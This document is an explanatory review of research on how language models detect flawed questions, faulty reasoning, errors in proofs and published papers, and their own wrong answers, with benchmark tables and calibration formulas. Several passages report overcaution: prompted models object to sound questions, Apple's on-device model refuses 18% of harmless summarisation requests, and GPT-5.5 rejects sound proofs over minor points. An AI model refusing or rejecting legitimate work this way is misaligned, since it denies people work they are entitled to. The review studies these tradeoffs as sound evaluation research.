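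Comparing the judges with one another can't reveal a bias that all three share, such as one toward short, blunt replies. Claude's responses averaged about 1,500 characters, while those from models with no known link to Claude averaged about 3,900. Having people grade a few hundred responses would help settle whether the judges share such a bias. Gostev says he read many responses to check the grading and that even some with the top grade seemed shaky, but he gives no figure for how often he agreed with the judges.

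The 80% agreement also depends on what counts as disagreement. Ashita Orbis found that the judges were not unanimous on 30% of the responses, while the benchmark's own summary reports disagreement on 18.6%. Much of the disagreement involves the middle grade, which the Gemini judge gave to 5% of responses and the other two judges gave to about 20%. This is tolerable when comparing scores of 91% and 48%, but not when comparing two models a few points apart.

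A more serious gap is that all 100 questions are nonsense. A program that replied "This question makes no sense" to everything would get a perfect score.

### Why sound questions belong in the test

A sound control is a valid question mixed in with the flawed ones to show whether a model objects to everything. A test with controls can measure both the hit rate, which is the share of flawed questions that a model objects to, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of controls that it objects to.

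Suppose that two models each answer 100 flawed and 100 sound questions.

| | Objects to flawed questions | Objects to sound questions | Hit rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Model B | 75 | 5 | 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 |

Model A ranks first on a test that has no sound questions as controls, but model B ranks first when the score is the rate of objecting to flawed questions minus the rate of objecting to sound ones. That score is zero for a model that objects to everything or to nothing.

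B's advantage is larger in ordinary use, where most questions are sound. If a quarter of questions are flawed, as in CREPE, then out of 1,000 questions A objects to 225 flawed ones and 300 sound ones, so about 43% of its objections are right. B objects to about 188 flawed questions and 38 sound ones, so about 83% of its objections are right.

Subtracting one rate from the other treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they may not be. A catches 15 more flawed questions per hundred than B, but also raises 35 more false alarms per hundred sound ones. When there are three sound questions for every flawed one, A is the better choice only if missing a flaw does more than seven times as much harm as a false alarm (35/15 × 3 = 7). Missing a flaw might be that harmful in a question about stopping chemotherapy, but probably not in one about indentation.

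#### What happens when researchers add them

Zhu and colleagues wrote another 150 cancer questions, had physicians confirm that they contained no false premise, and optimized a prompt that warned models about false premises. With this prompt, accuracy on the flawed questions rose to 80%, but the models also objected to 41% of the sound ones, and their scores on other medical benchmarks fell by a tenth. The gap between accuracy on flawed questions and false alarms on sound ones was therefore 39 percentage points. Without such a prompt, the best model corrected at most 43% of the false premises, so its gap could be as large or larger only if it objected to fewer than about 4% of the sound questions.

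Wagner found an even worse tradeoff with real forum questions. Instructing two small models to point out false assumptions made them object more often but did not help them distinguish flawed questions from sound ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, answered 120 flawed and 120 sound questions from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, it never explicitly contested a premise. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it contested 74% of the flawed questions and 57% of the sound ones. It claimed, for example, that Neosporin is not an antibiotic, though it is an antibiotic ointment. With the same instruction, Qwen2.5 7B contested slightly more of the sound questions than of the flawed ones.

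A model can also err by answering questions it should reject. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets developers use in apps on its devices. The model confidently answered 69% of the 110 questions with false premises and wrongly refused only 0.7% of the 150 sound control questions.

| Flawed questions from | Model and prompt | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Difference |
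|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | Optimized warning | 80% | 41% | 0.39 |
| CREPE | Llama 3.1 8B, told to challenge | 74% | 57% | 0.17 |
| CREPE | Qwen2.5 7B, told to challenge | 76% | 78% | −0.02 |
| On-device audit | Apple's model, no warning | 31% | 0.7% | 0.30 |

The rows come from different question sets, so they can't be used to rank the models. But Apple's model looks far worse than the two tested on CREPE when only hit rates are compared, and it doesn't look far worse on the measure in the last column.

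The audit also compared three other small models, which confidently answered far fewer of the false-premise questions: 26% for Gemma 3 4B, 13% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7% for Ministral 3B. An answer counted as confident if the model rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100, so a model could also lower its rate by giving lower confidence ratings.

False alarms are not confined to small models, as GPT-6 Astra's two wrong rejections in TheoPhysEval showed.

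#### Choosing the controls

Controls work only if they resemble the flawed questions. Wagner also used SelfAware, an older dataset whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. A simple classifier that saw only which words a question contained separated the two kinds very well. Many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical, so a model could do well by objecting to anything that sounds like philosophy. On CREPE, the same kind of classifier did only slightly better than chance.

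A false alarm rate also holds only for the task on which it was measured. Apple's model refused almost none of the 150 sound questions, but when Pandey and colleagues asked it to summarize 310 harmless texts, such as emails and news articles, it refused 18% of them.

Soohak's organizers could add controls with fairly little work. The benchmark's main part already has 340 sound problems, so they would only need to count how often models call one of them ill-posed.

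A benchmark can partly make up for not measuring false alarms by giving the mark only if the model names the actual flaw. A model that objects at random then earns little.

### Noticing a flaw and saying so

A model that answers a flawed question may have missed the flaw, or detected it and answered anyway. Gostev read the reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote before its answers on BullshitBench. He often found one line questioning the premise, then about twenty paragraphs trying to solve the problem. He guesses that developers trained the model heavily to solve tasks and hardly at all to recognize when it shouldn't.

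Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured how many errors models can find but don't report. They put errors into 1,200 mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad level. One problem gives the share of a library's 50 books that are in German first as 10% and later as 20%. Each model saw every flawed problem twice, once on its own and once with an instruction to check the premises. A model judge gave credit only for identifying the error.

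| Model | No instruction | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini went from the lowest rate of the 15 models tested to one of the highest, so it was clearly able to find most of the errors. It is harder to say whether it had found them the first time without reporting them, or hadn't looked for them. The length of the responses suggests that some models encounter the problem without reporting it. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 956 tokens for the sound version and 2,590 for the flawed one, but only 1,014 with the instruction to check.

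#### Signals inside the model

In an August 2026 study, Du and Hu looked inside eleven open-weight models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, for evidence that they detect flawed questions. The flawed questions break a formal rule, so the flaw is indisputable. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes answer 0. The study used two sets of paired questions, one in mathematics and one in programming.

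Before a model writes its first token, it has turned the prompt into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Du and Hu removed the main ways in which the hidden states of answerable questions differ among themselves, such as topic and format. They then computed the direction

d = (μ_U − μ_A) / ‖μ_U − μ_A‖,

where μ_U is the average of what remains for impossible questions and μ_A the average for answerable ones. A new question scores higher the more closely its own hidden state points along d.

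The average AUROC was 0.939. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed question scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Information that a question was impossible was therefore present before the model started to answer.

Du and Hu then asked why the models answered anyway. Earlier research had traced models' trained refusal of harmful requests to a single direction in their hidden states. If models used the same mechanism to reject impossible questions, that direction should roughly match the one that signals impossibility, and the cosine of the angle between them should be close to 1. It averaged 0.087, so the directions are almost at right angles. Du and Hu conclude that the models have a signal of impossibility but that it doesn't feed into their trained refusal.

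A signal that researchers can detect in a model may have no effect on what the model writes, so Du and Hu added the direction d to the hidden states while the models were writing. At the highest strength, Mistral 7B treated the question as invalid in 35% of its responses to programming questions that it had been answering normally. A random direction had almost no effect. This is fairly good evidence that the signal can influence behavior, but the effect was less consistent in other models, and language models labeled most of the responses.

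#### Natural questions are harder

Wagner's July 2026 results show that such signals are much weaker on real questions. He tested five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 500 sound and 500 flawed questions from CREPE.

| Signal | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Only the words in the question | 0.59 |
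| Hidden states | 0.69–0.78 |

Confidence here, calculated from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer, barely distinguished sound questions from false-premise ones. On SelfAware, the same kind of signal predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84. Wagner therefore treats whether an answer is correct and whether the question should have been answered as two separate axes. Filtering out low-confidence answers mainly addresses correctness.

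The models' hidden states did better than any of their written output. But the same method had reached 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, and most of that advantage disappeared on questions whose wording contains fewer clues. Du and Hu's score of 0.939 may drop similarly outside formal mathematics and code.

A signal of 0.7 is still useful. Wagner used it to select about a third of the questions to receive the instruction to challenge false assumptions. Llama 3.1 8B contested 42% of the flawed questions and 14% of the sound ones, a difference of 28 percentage points, compared with 17 when every question got the instruction. Wagner writes that this roughly triples the precision of the challenges, but by the usual definition, the share of objections that are justified, precision rose from 56% to 75%.

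A model can also object to a flawed question but correct it wrongly. When Llama explicitly contested a flawed question, an automatic comparison with a reference answer confirmed its correction only about half the time. Some of the other corrections were probably right but worded differently from the reference. In others, Llama replaced one false claim with another.

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect. For models that outsiders can only query, Pandey and colleagues suggest asking the same question several times and withholding the answer if the replies disagree. This cut confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3% in Apple's model. The method works because a model that makes up an answer tends to make up a different one each time. It would not catch a widespread misconception, which a model is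 likely to repeat on every run.

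## Finding the flaw in a given argument

A sound question can be answered with a flawed argument. To test whether models notice the flaw, researchers give a model a problem with a worked solution and ask whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Some tests require only a verdict on the whole solution, while more demanding ones also require the model to identify which step fails or explain why.

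### Why the final answer gets in the way

In many collections of flawed solutions, the flaw leads to a wrong answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains expert-checked solutions from medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and focuses on errors serious enough to make the conclusion wrong. A model that can solve the problem can reject such a solution without finding the error, because the solution's answer differs from its own.

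Checking only the final answer fails to catch a flawed method that gives the right answer. For example, a solution might reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s. A model that checks this by doing the division itself also gets 1/4, so it approves an invalid method.

Such cases are not rare, at least among small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyzed 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the study's threshold for soundness. These percentages depend on where the threshold is set, and leading models are far stronger, but a checker that only compares answers would have passed all of these responses.

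### Right answers with planted flaws

To remove the shortcut, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset called VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"). It has 1,001 mathematics solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH (a set of competition problems), and a newer collection based on both.

The study's grading instructions use a problem about a class of 24 students, where half are reading, a third are playing board games, and the rest are doing homework. A sound solution computes 24/2 = 12, 24/3 = 8, 12 + 8 = 20 and 24 − 20 = 4. The table applies each of the four planted flaws to this problem.

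| Flaw | Solutions in VAIR | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | The question no longer gives the class size or the fractions, but the solution uses them anyway |
| Missing reasoning | 228 | "24/2 = 12 and 24/3 = 8, so 4 students are doing homework" |
| Shuffled reasoning | 259 | "24 − 20 = 4. 12 + 8 = 20. 24/2 = 12. 24/3 = 8" |
| Circular reasoning | 256 | "Only the number 4 satisfies the conditions of the class, so the answer is 4" |

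The researchers used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to write the circular solutions in a confident academic tone and checked all the altered solutions by hand.

Two control sets contain 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers, the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. The models graded every solution from 0 to 3, where 3 means entirely correct. A grade counted as accurate if it was 3 for a sound solution or anything lower for a flawed one. The models also solved the original problems.

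Nine models took part, along with 195 American adults recruited online, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

| Task | Nine models | 195 people |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Accept a sound solution | 90.5–96.6% | 83.1% |
| Mark down a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4–99.9% | 80.3% |
| Mark down a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

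The models were close to perfect when a wrong answer revealed the flaw, but they scored lower on flawed solutions with right answers. On these, OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, scored 25.2%, GPT-5 51.6%, DeepSeek-R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. People scored only 6.3 points lower when grading these solutions than when solving problems.

In Sun and colleagues' study, the older models were clearly worse than ordinary people at evaluating reasoning, but the best models were not. The study concludes that people evaluate reasoning robustly and models don't, yet people wrongly marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions included as controls. People's hit rate minus their false alarm rate is about 0.58. No model's false alarm rate was above 9.5%, so Claude Fable 5 scores at least 0.74 on the same measure, while GPT-5 scores at most 0.48. People also had an easier set of problems.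 They graded only school arithmetic, while the models also graded competition problems and did worse on those.

#### Three accepted solutions

In one problem, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days, and the question is how many hours are left for Friday. The shuffled solution starts with the total for Monday to Thursday, then gives Friday's 19 hours, and only then works out the separate days. GPT-5.4 recalculated every value, found that they all matched, called the order "not ideal", and gave full marks.

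In another problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops, without mentioning the 15 miles. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but reasoned that the student must have used the number "internally", and also gave full marks.

The third solution is circular. Firefighters have raised $2,100 of their $6,300 goal in three hours, and the problem is to find the total time they need. The solution cites a "Principle of Constant Proportionality" and gives nine hours as certain, without calculating anything. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote that the calculation was missing and the explanation was too abstract, but it accepted the solution because the answer was right. Its instructions were to reject any solution with logical gaps, even if the final number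 was correct.

### Answer confirmation bias

Sun and colleagues call the cause *answer confirmation bias*. They argue that a model works out the answer, finds the same answer in the solution, and then overlooks or excuses errors in the steps. They offer three kinds of evidence, some better than others.

#### Reasoning traces

A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classified what the models wrote before giving their grades. It recorded whether each model solved the problem independently or followed the solution line by line, and whether it missed, excused or penalized the flaw. Many models solved the problem independently. Models often missed or excused the flaw when the solution's answer was right, but none excused it when the answer was wrong.

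Haiku's labels are rough, so the quoted traces are more persuasive than the totals. On 100 traces that people also labeled, Haiku agreed with them 73% of the time about the method and 75% of the time about the treatment of the flaw. Always choosing the most common label would have given 62% and 65%. The definition of independent solving also included glossing over the student's steps, so the label already contained part of what the analysis was supposed to find. For commercial models, Haiku had access to only a summary of the reasoning.

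#### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. The researchers trained one to tell sound solutions from flawed ones, using only cases that the model had graded correctly. The probe for gpt-oss-20b was right about 89% of the time on new cases of that kind, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

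They also applied probes at ten points during the model's reasoning. For flawed solutions that the model eventually accepted, the estimated probability that the solution was sound started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The model's reasoning seems to have removed its initial uncertainty about these solutions.

Another possible explanation is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict rather than whether the solution is correct. The two always agree in the training cases, so such a probe could still score 89%. It would fail on flawed solutions that the model accepts, and its estimate would drift towards acceptance as the verdict approached.

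A later analysis, with probes trained on all the cases, helps somewhat.

| Flaw | gpt-oss-20b's own verdicts | Probe on its hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% |

To reach 84.0% on shuffled solutions, the probe must have identified roughly four in five of those that the model accepted. The model's hidden state therefore evidently contained information about the disorder, much as Du and Hu found for impossible questions. But the probe reads the hidden state at the end of the solution, and the last step of a shuffled solution is often an intermediate calculation that doesn't lead to the answer stated after it. The probe may therefore have detected an odd ending rather than an invalid argument. For missing premises, the probe was no more accurate than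 the model's verdict, so the model seems to have missed them.

#### Causal patching

In the last experiment, the researchers changed the model's hidden states directly. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and copied each one with the final answer raised by one, so that 19 became 20. They ran the model on the copy and saved its hidden states at the answer. Then they ran it on the original and replaced the hidden states at the answer with the saved ones. The written solution still contained the right answer, but the model now processed it as a wrong one.

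Across four open-weight models, this turned 52% to 86% of the acceptances into rejections. Overwriting a single layer changed 14% to 47% of them. The rates were similar for all four flaws.

This is good evidence that the answer influences the verdict, but a model should reject a solution with a wrong answer anyway. In one published example, gpt-oss-20b first accepted a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After the patching, it rejected the solution because one coefficient was 22 instead of 21, but didn't object to the circular reasoning. So the experiment doesn't show that models would find the flaw if the right answer weren't there. Deleting the final answer from the solution, instead of making it wrong, would come closer to testing that.

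### Is a skipped step a flaw?

The leading models caught most of the circular solutions in VAIR. They had the most trouble with missing and shuffled steps, the two flaws a reasonable grader might forgive.

Every written argument leaves out some steps, and whether a step like 40 − 15 = 25 can be omitted depends on the reader. The 195 people scored close to chance on the solutions with missing reasoning. If most adults can't decide whether these solutions are flawed, the category probably measures how strict a reader is more than how well they reason. A shuffled solution is also easier to defend than a circular one, because it contains everything a reader needs and people often state a conclusion before the reasons.

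The grading instructions partly answer this objection. They included a shuffled solution to the problem about the class, with a grade of 1 and an explanation that the illogical order was a significant error. GPT-5.4 gave Jake's solution full marks even though its instructions contained this example, so it failed to apply the stated standard, even if that standard is debatable. None of the examples showed a skipped step, though, and the scoring guide only mentioned "logical leaps".

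Any grade below 3 counts as detection, so a model that takes off a point for clumsy wording gets the same credit as one that identifies the circularity. Claude Fable 5's 83.4% is the share of flawed solutions it marked down, and the share in which it found the planted flaw could be lower.

Newer models mostly do better. Scores rose from 25.2% for o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5 in about two years, but in an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.4 scored 47.9%, lower than the older GPT-5 at 52.5%. Sun and colleagues blame training that rewards only correct final answers, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways. They also acknowledge that some developers may already have found a remedy.

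Process reward models, which are trained specifically to score individual steps, can have the same problem. One from the Qwen family marked down 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong final answers, but only 67.8% of those with right ones. It also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions. The researchers suggest that the training labels are to blame for the missed flaws. Developers often label a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model fills a gap in the reasoning without saying so and still reaches the right answer, so the step after the gap gets a good label.

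Some independent evidence supports large differences between models. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had each model write a right answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, then asked the same model to judge it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5 scored −0.05 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90. But the much older GPT-4o scored 1.00, and a model can get a low score by failing to write a bad explanation. The scores measure whether a model agrees with itself, which is only loosely related to catching someone else's mistake.

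### Longer proofs

A proof problem usually states the conclusion in advance. If the theorem is true, even a flawed proof of it reaches a correct conclusion, so checking the last line cannot reveal the flaw.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on proofs for olympiad-level problems. Language models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a model that accepts every proof scores 50%. Average scores over three prompts ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

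One prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3 points, because the model began to reject sound proofs. Instructions to look for false premises had a similar effect on the models Wagner tested.

Naik and colleagues read some of the flawed proofs that models had accepted and found two recurring failures. Sometimes the model restated the bad step and accepted it. At other times it invented the missing justification and then treated it as part of the proof, as DeepSeek-R1 did with Henry's 15 miles. One of their remedies uses this tendency by having the model repair the proof and then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

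To find out whether small models could detect the errors, the researchers had an AI agent search for better prompts. With a set of 12 prompts, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b identified 137 of 140 known errors in at least one of its attempts. The strictest single prompt caught only 108. This shows that the model can do most of the necessary mathematics, but it isn't a usable checker, because these prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of sound proofs. A second set of prompts, which accepts a proof if at least 8 of 12 runs approve it, raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points. Another model had written the descriptions of the 140 errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of those descriptions by hand.

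#### University mathematics

Models do worse as judges of university-level proofs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) has 272 problems from ten fields, for which five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more is a pass. Seven language models then graded the same proofs.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
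|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the judge best aligned with the experts, because its overall pass rate is closest to theirs. Overall pass rate is a poor measure of agreement, because passing flawed proofs and failing sound ones partly cancel out in the total. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones. By the published rates, GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer errors of both kinds.

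A proof counts as "flawed" here if the experts scored it below 0.9, which includes nearly complete proofs. Accepting one of those is a smaller mistake than accepting nonsense, so the 38.0% figure somewhat overstates how often judges accept bad arguments. The bias also depends on the subject. Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, while some judges were harsher than the experts in complex analysis, where specialists allow proofs to omit standard steps.

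### Saying which step is wrong

Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on supervising AI systems looks only at whether the judge's verdict is right. A judge that rejects a bad proof for a bad reason is right only by luck, and they note that it gives little reason to expect success on harder problems.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how often this happens. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs, distinguishing fatal errors from slips that a minor correction would fix. A model got full credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if its explanation matched the experts' account of the error. Another language model checked the match, and its verdicts agreed with people's 96.7% of the time.

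| Model | Accepts sound proofs | Rejects flawed proofs | Rejects them for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete explanation in about a quarter of its correct rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only about 8% of its own, but it accepted most of the flawed proofs. Ranking the models by correct verdicts alone would not show this difference in their explanations.

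The proofs are harder to judge than a random sample, because Kong and colleagues kept those on which a smaller model's verdicts varied between runs. The experts' standard also leaves room for disagreement, as in the dispute about skipped steps, but here the model was stricter. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 sound proofs, and in 94 cases it treated something minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error.

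Other tests require models to locate the first error. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 350 algebra and number theory proofs, divided into steps. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a proof was sound in 88.3% of cases, but only 72.3% of its answers were fully correct, which for a flawed proof also required identifying the first bad step. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 71.1% and 48.0%. Sound proofs count the same way in both figures, so the gap comes entirely from flawed proofs that the models rejected while identifying the wrong step.

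A proof may contain a misprint in its second step and a fatal gap in its ninth, so Kong and colleagues had experts read each proof to the end. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses Hard2Verify, an existing set of 200 proofs in which every step has its own label. Such labels let researchers count the sound steps that a model wrongly flags as well as the bad steps that it misses.

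#### Checking steps by computer

Checking a written proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, may still require a model's judgment, because someone has to translate the proof into Lean first. If the proof argues from a to b and then from b to c, and the step to b is invalid, a program that is free to find its own route may prove c directly from a and report success. It would then miss the flaw, just as a check of only the final answer would.

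Wang and colleagues' system therefore splits a proof into small steps and has Lean test suspicious ones separately. Before it trusts a result, a language model compares the Lean statement with the original claim and computes

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall match,

where each part lies between 0 and 1. A translation that drops an assumption or reverses an implication gets a low score, and the system revises it or ignores the result.

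With GPT-5.4, this raised the share of exact answers from 72.3% to 81.4%. Without the faithfulness filter, the share was 70.9%, slightly lower than when the model judged the proof unaided. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved more, from 53.7% to 74.0%, and it reached 71.1% with the small steps alone and no formal checking. Its main difficulty was apparently keeping track of a long argument, since it could judge many of the same inferences one at a time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, similarly found that models writing proofs in a simple logical language that a program can check often made invalid inferences that they rejected when they saw them in isolation.

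### Errors in published papers

Scientific papers are a harder test, because nobody has divided them into steps and most of the text is correct. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., May 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted. The errors include faulty equations and proofs, duplicated images and inconsistent data. A model's answer counted only if it gave the right location and described the same error.

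The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were on the list. No other model found more than about 10% of the errors. Results varied widely by type of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, reused 29 of the errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass, while Google's tool found 89.7%, or 26 of the 29. The tool divides a paper into sections, sends each to a separate reviewing agent and then merges the reports.

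Jayaram and colleagues set these figures beside SPOT's 21.1%, which makes the progress look larger than it was. SPOT's figure covers all 91 errors, including those in images, and its marking was stricter than the new marking, which accepted any logically equivalent description. The tool also searches the web while merging its reports, and some of these papers have public retraction notices, so it could in principle have found the answer there. Even so, 26 out of 29 is a very good result for errors that the papers' authors had missed.

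#### False alarms in real papers

It is much harder to say how many of a model's complaints about a paper are wrong. SPOT treats its list of errors as complete, so a genuine but unreported error counts as a false alarm. Son and colleagues considered such cases very unlikely. *To Err Is Human* (2025) suggests otherwise, at least for papers about AI. In that study, researchers checked all 316 problems that an AI system had reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). That is more than four mistakes per paper, compared with about one per paper on SPOT's list. Most were minor, but the reviewers rated 86 as substantive. SPOT's figure of 6.1% for o3 is therefore probably too low, though o3 was also a weaker model and was working in many more fields.

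Jayaram and colleagues' comparison covers only the errors the systems found. When Google offered its tool to authors before two computer science conferences, 55.8% of respondents at one and 64.8% at the other said its comments were mostly or entirely factual. More than a third at each evidently disagreed, although over 90% found the comments helpful.

Researchers can test AI reviewers by planting errors in real papers and counting how many the systems catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the three best systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers. Two open-weight models built for reviewing caught less than 3% of all the planted errors, even in machine learning, their own field. This method doesn't settle which reports are false alarms, because an error that nobody planted may be a real mistake in the original paper.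 Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) acknowledges about its own set of 100.

All the systems in that last test had trouble with errors of omission, where the paper leaves out something necessary. Models and people also had trouble with the missing steps in VAIR. Unlike a false statement, an omission isn't on the page, so to notice it, readers have to know what the argument needs and avoid filling it in themselves.

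## Confidence in wrong answers

Comparing a model's confidence with its results is one way to test whether it can detect its own mistakes, as opposed to those in a proof or paper it reviews. If the model is much less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, users can tell which answers to check without knowing the correct answers themselves.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) requests the model's reasoning, a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. This works with any model that writes text. But the model produces the percentage in the same way as the rest of its reply, so it may write "95%" mostly because it usually writes that number. A developer could train it to write "60%" instead without making it better at identifying which of its answers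 are wrong.

Researchers can also calculate a model's confidence by multiplying the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. The result is the probability of one particular wording, so a model that strongly favors Istanbul may still divide its probability between "Istanbul" and "The city is Istanbul". Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because researchers can compare the probabilities of the option letters. When a model reasons at length before answering, its final answer is mostly copied from the conclusion it has already written, so the probability can be close to 100% even if the reasoning was shaky.

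The third method asks the model the same question repeatedly and uses the percentage of replies that agree as the confidence. If 14 of 20 replies agree, the confidence is 70%. Pandey and colleagues used this kind of agreement to catch made-up replies. The method takes a lot of computation, and for written answers someone has to decide which replies mean the same thing. A mistake that the model repeats every time also gets a confidence of 100%.

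The three methods can give different numbers for the same answer, so a calibration figure means little unless readers know which method produced it.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, between 0 and 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort the N answers into groups with similar confidence. Group m has nₘ answers, an accuracy of accₘ and an average confidence of confₘ. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size:

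ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accₘ − confₘ|.

HLE uses the root-mean-square (RMS) version, which gives large gaps more weight:

RMS calibration error = √[Σₘ (nₘ/N) × (accₘ − confₘ)²].

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and result:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

For all three, lower is better. None of them measures discrimination on its own, which is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. AUROC does. Wagner and Du and Hu used it to compare flawed questions with sound ones, but here it compares right answers with wrong ones:

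AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong),

where c_right and c_wrong are the confidences in a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. As before, 0.5 is chance.

#### Ten questions, six right

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 90%, and model B gives every answer 60%. Model C gives its six right answers 90% and its four wrong ones 20%.

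| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0.14 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.022 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 90% | 60% | 20% |

Model A's ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Model C has two groups, so its ECE is 0.6 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.2| = 0.14. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.022.

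Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the four wrong answers, because it is 60% for every answer. Model C has a worse calibration error than B, yet discarding its answers with confidence below 50% removes all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Calibration error alone therefore doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

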